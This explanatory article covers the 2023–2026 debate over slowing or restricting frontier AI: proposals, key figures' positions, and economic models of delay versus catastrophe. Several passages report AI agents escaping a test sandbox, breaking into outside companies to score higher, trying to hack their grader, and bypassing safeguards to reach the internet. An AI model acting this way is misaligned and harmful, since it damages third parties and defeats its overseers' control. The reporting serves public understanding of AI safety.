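# Expert Disagreement on Accelerating or Restricting AI Development

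## What accelerating and restricting AI mean

People who build, fund and govern artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast it should advance. Supporters of acceleration want AI development to go as fast as it can, with few or no special limits. Supporters of restriction want deliberate limits on developing or releasing AI, from a required test to a ban. Industry leaders can favour more restriction than the government does. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with the most capable models, were asking for slower development. President Trump rejected the idea and favoured minimal regulation because he sees AI as a contest with China, as Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

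Each camp holds a range of positions, and people often attack a proposal that nobody on the other side has made. David Manheim, who took part in a 2023 written debate on pausing AI, was surprised by "how misleading the terms being used were". He thought many opponents were arguing against something other than what supporters had in mind. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, sorts the contributions into five positions. According to Alexander, everyone who held them thought AI was dangerous.

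### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett use a narrower definition, under which a frontier model must nearly match or exceed the best existing models and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They stress that this excludes the vast majority of models. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers need a measurable substitute, and most proposals use compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, warned that companies would get around any such threshold, for instance by building models smaller than GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time) that made better use of their size.

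Capabilities are what an AI system can do. Alignment is the work of making its aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The break-in demonstrated the agents' capabilities, and it was also a failure of alignment because nobody had asked them to attempt it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage. This is why most people who want to slow AI want to slow capabilities and speed up alignment research. The two are hard to separate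 in practice, since alignment researchers learn more when they can experiment on advanced models.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that builds more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The number of human researchers and their working hours limit ordinary progress. If AI does the research, that limit rises a little with each generation of models, and progress could outpace the people trying to understand it. Amodei believes the process began across the industry around the summer of 2026. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies were more guarded in a joint statement that July, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

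### The range of proposals

A company obtains chips, trains a model on them, uses the model in its own research, and releases it to customers. A limit can apply at any of these stages. The table lists proposals from least to most strict.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who enforces it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active acceleration | Nothing particular to AI | Courts, under general law | No limit to end |
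| Voluntary company restraint | Whatever the company picks, usually training or release | The company | When the company decides |
| Disclosure rules | Secrecy about safety; training and release stay free | Governments, so far US states | Standing law |
| Required testing with power to block release | Release | A government, relying on outside testers | For each model, when it passes |
| Pacing | The rate at which capabilities grow, including through automated research | Outside evaluators check; companies and governments set the limits | No date; it lasts while safety work needs the time |
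| Conditional pause | Training, release, access and publication, for a dangerous model and similar ones | Public pressure, an auditor or a regulator | When safety thresholds are met |
| Lasting ban on superintelligence | Training above a set level, backed by control of chips | Governments acting together | When scientists agree it is safe and the public consents |

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued for acceleration in September 2026, saying, "Run as fast as you can." Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quoted the remark from the Guardian. An active accelerationist wants the government to remove obstacles for AI companies, not just leave them alone.

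Voluntary restraint already happens. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the July break-ins. Voluntary restraint is weak because a company can resume development whenever it chooses and its competitors need not stop.

Disclosure rules require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. They are the strictest measure on this list that American states have put into law for frontier models. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed them. Amodei explains in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, why Anthropic backed these laws first. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules written then would probably have been the wrong ones. Disclosure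 would produce the evidence for better rules later.

By June, Amodei thought this evidence had arrived, and he proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. A qualified outside body would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei would limit this power to those four dangers and wants safeguards against political favouritism in its use.

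A check at release does not cover risks that arise earlier. OpenAI's agents did their damage during an internal test, before any question of release arose, and a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Pacing addresses this earlier stage by slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

A pause stops the training of more capable models, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Alaga and Schuett describe the conditional kind in detail. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, withholds it and similar models from release, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research. Other developers are told of the failure and do the same. Researchers then work out what went wrong and add protections, and work resumes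 once the model meets a safety threshold. The scheme has four versions of increasing strength: developers might pause purely under public pressure, agree among themselves beforehand to pause, share an auditor whose findings bind them all, or be required by law to pause.

Alaga and Schuett leave open the hard part, which is where to set the threshold. Regulators would repeatedly halt useful work if they set it too low and would miss a dangerous model if they set it too high.

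Other versions of the pause differ in timing. Advocates of what Alexander calls a "surgical" pause would wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, then pause development for almost as long as their lead over rivals allows. They would need to know when danger was near and how big their lead was, and they might not know either. Manheim preferred a pause that lasts until governments have set up an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to inspect frontier models.

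Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental work. The case for banning it rests on doubts about testing. An AI system might behave well during inspection and badly afterwards, or be dangerous even inside the laboratory that tests it. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that, to enforce a halt to frontier AI development, governments would monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries outside the agreement. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that such a halt would be hard to sustain. Chips improve and training methods get more efficient, so a given level of capability takes less hardware every year, and eventually someone could train a dangerous model on a laptop. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power. Alexander could imagine a total stop gaining a few decades.

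### Slowing and regulating are different demands

Regulating AI changes who makes decisions about it and under what rules, but doesn't necessarily slow its development. A legislature can pass a disclosure rule, for example, that leaves the pace about the same. A company can also slow down without any new law.

David Sacks holds that AI companies worried about the technology are free to slow down, but he opposes regulation. Sacks is a venture investor who served as the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, since they were the frontier, and to stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He objected to waiving antitrust law, which restrains competitors from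 making deals with one another, "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to replacing product liability, the law under which injured people sue a manufacturer, with a government approval process. Sacks does not appear to hope for a slowdown himself. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he described the fears about AI as "becoming a panic".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, takes the opposite view. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026; roughly "Certify, don't slow"), a Ukrainian report of a Guardian article, describes his criticism of pacing. Russell does not think developers can simply slow progress and hope that this leaves enough time for safety research. He compares this to Boeing releasing a new airliner every year and hoping to finish the tests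 in time. He wants governments to certify each system as safe before launch, even if that takes more than a year. His rule may well cause delay, perhaps a great deal of it, though he is not asking for delay itself. Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, doubts that any delay is necessary. She wants oversight across an AI system's whole life, and *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (Revell, 2026) reports the case she made to Congress.

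Sacks, like Russell, would rely on law, but he would have courts act after a harm, whereas Russell would have certifiers act before it. From 9 December 2026 the European Union applies strict liability to standalone software, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. For ordinary harms, lawsuits may be enough to discipline developers. Alaga and Schuett reserve their pause for dangers where a remedy after the event would come too late, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is over whether frontier AI poses such dangers.

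### Who counts as an expert

No single profession has all the expertise needed to judge how fast AI should be developed. A sound judgement depends on what the models can do, how they behave, how rival companies and countries would respond, what a government could enforce, and what harm delay would do.

Technologists inside the frontier companies know things that nobody else does, because they see models months before release and see how they fail. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was describing work he directs when he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He was also among the employees who signed the July 2026 statement, and Fortune (2026) listed senior scientists from Meta and Google DeepMind among the signatories. But running a training programme teaches little about how Beijing would respond to an American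 slowdown. Academic researchers have fewer commercial ties, though they mostly work with models the companies have already released.

Alaga and Schuett cite a 2023 expert survey in which 93% of respondents thought companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey had only 51 respondents, so the result depends heavily on whom the organisers asked.

Policymakers know what a legislature will pass and what an agency can enforce, but they depend on others for knowledge of the models themselves. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers call the recent behaviour of AI agents, which they know about from published reports, "a warning shot". Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good economic trade-offs, a point usually associated with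 the economist Friedrich Hayek.

Investors know what customers will pay for, how much capital the next model needs and which companies could survive a delay. This knowledge directly helps them estimate the cost of slowing down, but helps them little in judging whether a model is safe. Many people fit more than one description. Sacks is an investor who advises the president, and Amodei is a scientist whose company has to raise money.

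### History, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Thousands of scientists and business people signed, but the laboratories carried on. Many signatories had little faith in the specific request, and the organisers of a debate later that year could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten describes the letter as a compromise that people signed to show support for various stronger ideas.

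In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement declaring that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy, which helps explain how competitors could all sign it. It also introduced ordinary politics to the idea of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

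A movement in the other direction, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, had already taken shape on Twitter in 2022 among a few mostly pseudonymous writers. The name is a play on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had paid for much of the early work on AI safety. The best known of the writers posted as "Beff Jezos", and in December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and then founded a computing company. Verdon and his allies drew on thermodynamics to argue that life and intelligence tend to spread and capture more energy, that markets and technology continue this process, and that people should speed it up instead of trying to steer it. Most who took up the label cared less about the physics than about the conclusion that delay itself does harm and that central control of AI is the greater danger. The venture capitalist Marc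 Andreessen brought similar views to a much larger audience with a manifesto in October 2023.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a stricter demand than its earlier one for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. They wanted the ban to last until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. They did not specify who would decide when these conditions had been met.

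## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and that authoritarian governments would continue regardless of what democracies agreed. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down. In between, Anthropic published figures on how much of its own work AI was doing, and a group of OpenAI's agents attacked other companies.

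### Anthropic's June paper

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* appeared on 4 June. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company. Most of it is evidence of how far Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had taken over building the next Claude.

In May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits in early 2025. The typical engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark warn that this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent guessed that they produced four times as much with the best model as they would without AI. Favaro and Clark think that estimate is somewhat high too.

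Besides writing code, building a model involves running experiments and deciding which ones are worth running. Claude was already very good at running them. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which the model gets code for training a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

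In a larger trial, Claude agents worked on an open problem in alignment research, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the work by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

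The evidence on judgement is thinner. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had chosen these moments because the human had room to do better. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments, when the human's move was already strong. Favaro and Clark accept that people are still better at choosing what to work on, but doubt that this slows progress much, since most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

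They thought progress was unlikely to stall and that the evidence pointed to a future in which AI does most of the research while people set its direction. They were least sure what would happen if AI built its successors entirely on its own. Small faults in alignment could then compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Anthropic expected to slow or pause if the other developers near the frontier did the same and could prove it. Favaro and Clark wrote that one developer could stop immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead. A joint pause would need well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. The laboratories would also have to verify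 that the others had stopped, which is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

### The July statement

A month later, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees across the industry asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technology and institutions that would let people control how fast automated AI development advances. An early version listed 1,171 signatories, and the count later passed 1,200.

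The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development without committing their employers to use them, which made it easy for people at competing companies to sign together. Amodei and Clark signed, as did OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Some wanted more than the text called for. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive it.

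### Amodei's September essay

The break-ins that OpenAI disclosed in July became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face, one of the victims, hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated the incident. In August OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources into safety, as Heath (2026) reported for TIME in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. By 11 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised with his staff the idea of a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that getting competitors to agree might be hard.

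Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. He wrote that one of the two developments that had persuaded him was recursive self-improvement, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He argued that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

The other was the incident itself. The agents had worked together to attack targets unrelated to their task, and individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within six to twelve months, a similar group with better abilities might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not treat the incident as one company's failure,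 because milder ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown earlier. He wrote that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have learned little by slowing down to study their alignment. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how alignment fails. He believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

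His plan had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators, meaning outside safety assessors, continuing access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to do, so it needs government support.
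3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators at once, whatever other companies did, and asked governments to require the same of them. Amodei cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but he put them first because outsiders would otherwise have no way to verify a promise to go slower. The limits on speed came in the later steps, which no company could take alone.

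### Who agreed, and to what

Altman replied the same day in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He also promised evaluators the same employee-like access. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also agreed in public by that night. It also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters.

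These people supported different things. Altman's one concrete promise was about evaluators. The pause he had discussed with his staff would have gone further, but it was to be voluntary, whereas Amodei was asking governments to help set limits. Hassabis had already supported the ability to slow down, as a Google colleague, Stephanie Chan, wrote in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, but a person can want that ability without seeing a reason to use it yet. Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and founded xAI the same year. A chief executive can sincerely favour pacing in general and still oppose any particular law that would bring it about.

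Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already dissented two days before the essay came out, with the uncompromising advice to "run as fast as you can." Earlier that year he had complained that constant talk of doom frightens people away from the investment that makes AI safer and more useful.

According to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), President Trump also rejected a slowdown, and Washington called the whole thing a hoax. David Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried. Beijing did not take up the proposal either. But the Trump administration had intervened in the industry in June, when, as Parekh recalls, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Later in the autumn, the heads of AI companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which supports steps similar to embedded evaluators.

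In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building data centres for AI, to give democracy a chance to catch up and to keep the benefits from going only to the very rich. Such a moratorium would eventually affect everyone who needs computing power, including companies that only run existing models, whereas Amodei's limits would apply only to a handful of frontier developers.

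### Resignations and Bengio's appeal

Some people who worked on these systems had stopped trusting their employers to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter, *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

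On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow them, in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people did, it would undercut the strategy on which Amodei founded Anthropic, which he calls a "race to the top". A careful company shows that safe practices are possible, and competition then pushes the others to copy them. Much of that competition is for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices had won them over. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This works only while people who care about safety are willing to take jobs at frontier companies.

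Opposition to Anthropic grew louder in November. On the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes both events and presents parts of Amodei's next essay as an answer to such critics.

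### The November essay

Amodei published that essay on 30 November. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and were due to take control in January, which improved the prospects for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that they might still get a chilly response from the White House. Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

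1. A company assesses the risks of a new frontier model each time it begins to train it or to use it internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test and audit frontier models. The government can block a release, and it can also block training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company has to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
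5. An agency blocks the training or use of models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

In June Amodei had proposed letting the government block or reverse a release. He now wanted it to be able to stop work inside a company. He also wanted a defined administrative process for such decisions so that officials could not make them arbitrarily or in secret. Michael Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst who writes about the technology industry, thinks the testing and capability rules together come close to a licence to train. In *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), he calls this the most far-reaching idea in the essay and the one that got the least attention.

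The speed limit was new. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. He does not object to companies using AI to filter data or make their chips run more efficiently, as they have for years, but he would forbid models from building their successors one after another without human involvement or understanding. To draw a line in between, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later models. The wait would apply however fast automated research became, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

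In September he had suggested pacing the frontier more generally with either a cap on the compute that companies use for capabilities research or capability thresholds. He now preferred thresholds, because they let a company keep advancing if it makes its models safer. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, prefers compute caps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that officials could not avoid contested judgement calls about which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He would still rather give the government the power to block models than trust the companies to weigh the risks themselves.

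Amodei wanted the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. Sacks had accused the companies of wanting an approval process in place of product liability, but Amodei was now asking for both, at least on paper. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who reproduced the July statement, often criticises Anthropic but strongly agreed on both points. He nonetheless rejects the strategy behind them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He thinks that Anthropic's "top" is woefully inadequate and that the company speeds up the race to superintelligence to lead it.

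Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed the start of training on its next model from November until at least January, to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. It separately paused the general release of new advanced models until the filters that catch misuse improve, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. More than 100 people, some of them senior, were moving from building models to safety and security. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei described these measures as experiments, according to Parekh, and said no security incident had prompted the delay.

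Lifland's group estimated that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by roughly three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout. Amodei considers a six-week training delay a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. All of these delay figures are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low.

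OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei published his. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards proved effective. Altman had told a UN Security Council briefing early in November that developers should put off training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong case" for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). But Altman and Brockman's proposal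 gave the government no role, as Parekh noticed, and included no waiting period or means of enforcement.

| Person | Role | What they would slow | Who would enforce it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Growth in frontier capabilities, especially through AI that builds AI | A government agency, helped by embedded evaluators | Safety work needs time to keep up |
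| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Training without a very strong case for human control | Developers, under shared standards; no outside enforcer named | People should stay in control of the future |
| Eli Lifland | Forecaster, AI Futures Project | All AI research and development, starting with a pause | Governments, through an international deal | Learning to align superintelligence will take many years |
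| Bernie Sanders | US senator | Construction of AI data centres | Congress | Democracy needs time to catch up |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | Nothing | Nobody | Investment and progress make AI safer |
| Donald Trump | US president | Nothing | Nobody | The United States is competing with China |

Amodei still rejected a full pause, writing that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because its benefits are so large. He also believes that AI can be built safely and that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

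Lifland doubts that a slowdown within the United States could achieve this. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

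## How the benefits of speed are weighed against catastrophe

Amodei and Lifland both think frontier AI could end in catastrophe, but Lifland would slow it far more, partly because their forecasts differ. Even if everyone accepted the same forecasts, people would still disagree about how much would be lost in a year's delay and whose losses count.

### A break-even rule

As an illustration, suppose a government can let a company launch a very powerful AI system now or make it wait a year. A launch now ends in catastrophe with probability p. If catastrophe counts as zero and success as one, launching now is worth 1 − p. Waiting loses a share d of the value of success but cuts the probability of catastrophe by some amount c, so it is worth (1 − p + c)(1 − d). Waiting is the better choice when

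c > (1 − p) · d / (1 − d)

Suppose the risk of catastrophe from AI is 10%. One voter cares about people who are alive today and hopes that AI will cure ageing and disease. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If the only loss from waiting is that these people miss the cure, a year's delay gives up 0.75% of the benefit of success, and it is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.68 percentage points. Another voter cares about everyone who might ever live. For her, a year's delay gives up a tiny part of the benefit, say 0.01%, so it has to cut the risk by only a little more than 0.009 percentage points.

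If both voters accept that a year of safety work would lower the risk from 10% to 9.8%, the first should want to launch and the second should want to wait, even though they agree on every fact.

The rule is crude because it scores every catastrophe as zero, though a permanent dictatorship might be worse than extinction and a disaster with many survivors would be better. It also assigns no value to the ordinary year people live through while waiting. It covers a single decision, whereas a real government could look at new evidence after a year and decide again, and it leaves out rivals, who might launch first and raise the risk. Finally, d is an average, so the threshold differs between individuals. An 85-year-old has roughly a 10% chance of dying within the year, so for her alone the threshold is 10 points and waiting would have to remove the entire risk.

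### How much extinction risk is wealth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked out how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), society must decide how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% each year but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

Whether running the AI is worth the risk depends on the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so the ratio is roughly 6. The risk is worth taking as long as this ratio stays below the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is 10. As people get richer, further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. They should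 stop running the AI when it reaches 10.

How much extinction risk people should accept to get richer from AI depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

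If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never switch the AI on, whichever curvature is right, because 10 divided by 2 is less than 6. Jones says he made up both risk figures. In this model, the difference between a 1% risk and a 2% risk can mean 40 years of growth or none, and nobody today could reliably tell the two risks apart.

His second model has a single gamble at the start. Either everyone dies, or growth rises from 2% a year to 10%. In an extreme version, consumption instead becomes infinite at once. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

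| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth is worth only a 7.1% risk because wellbeing has a ceiling when the curvature of utility is 2. In Jones's units, the average American is at 6 today and infinite consumption would bring her to 7. A person with no other prospect of getting richer would accept at most a one-in-seven risk for that gain. But ordinary growth would deliver half of it anyway, so she should accept at most a one-in-fourteen risk.

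Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. So for anyone with ordinary views about money, the case for taking large risks depends far more on medicine than on economic growth.

Jones also varied the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. If AI only makes people richer, a lower rate makes them more cautious, because they place more value on the long future they would be risking, while the gain still has a ceiling. In the limit, they should accept no risk. If AI also halves the death rate, the effect reverses. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, a much lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

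This last figure partly reflects Jones's choice to sum everyone's wellbeing, because with births fixed, fewer deaths mean more people. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population doubles, so someone who sums wellbeing should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange for the longer lives. Jones points out that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the extinction risk is much worse, and they would set all of these limits lower.

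The models also leave out the possibility that AI might become safer in the meantime, which is the main reason people give for waiting. Tom Houlden added this possibility in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had affected his results on pausing, and that the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

### Irreversible harm

In Jones's model, society knows the odds from the start. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, asked what to do when people don't know at first whether a technology is dangerous but can find out over time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back, and the damage is proportional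 to how capable the technology has become. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that these harmed learning.

In this model, every year without a disaster is evidence of safety. Suppose people initially believe there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, a disaster would take ten years on average to occur. After ten years without one, they should put the chance at only about 8%. As the estimated risk falls, more sectors should adopt the technology, beginning with those where it could do the least harm. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly confident that the technology is safe.

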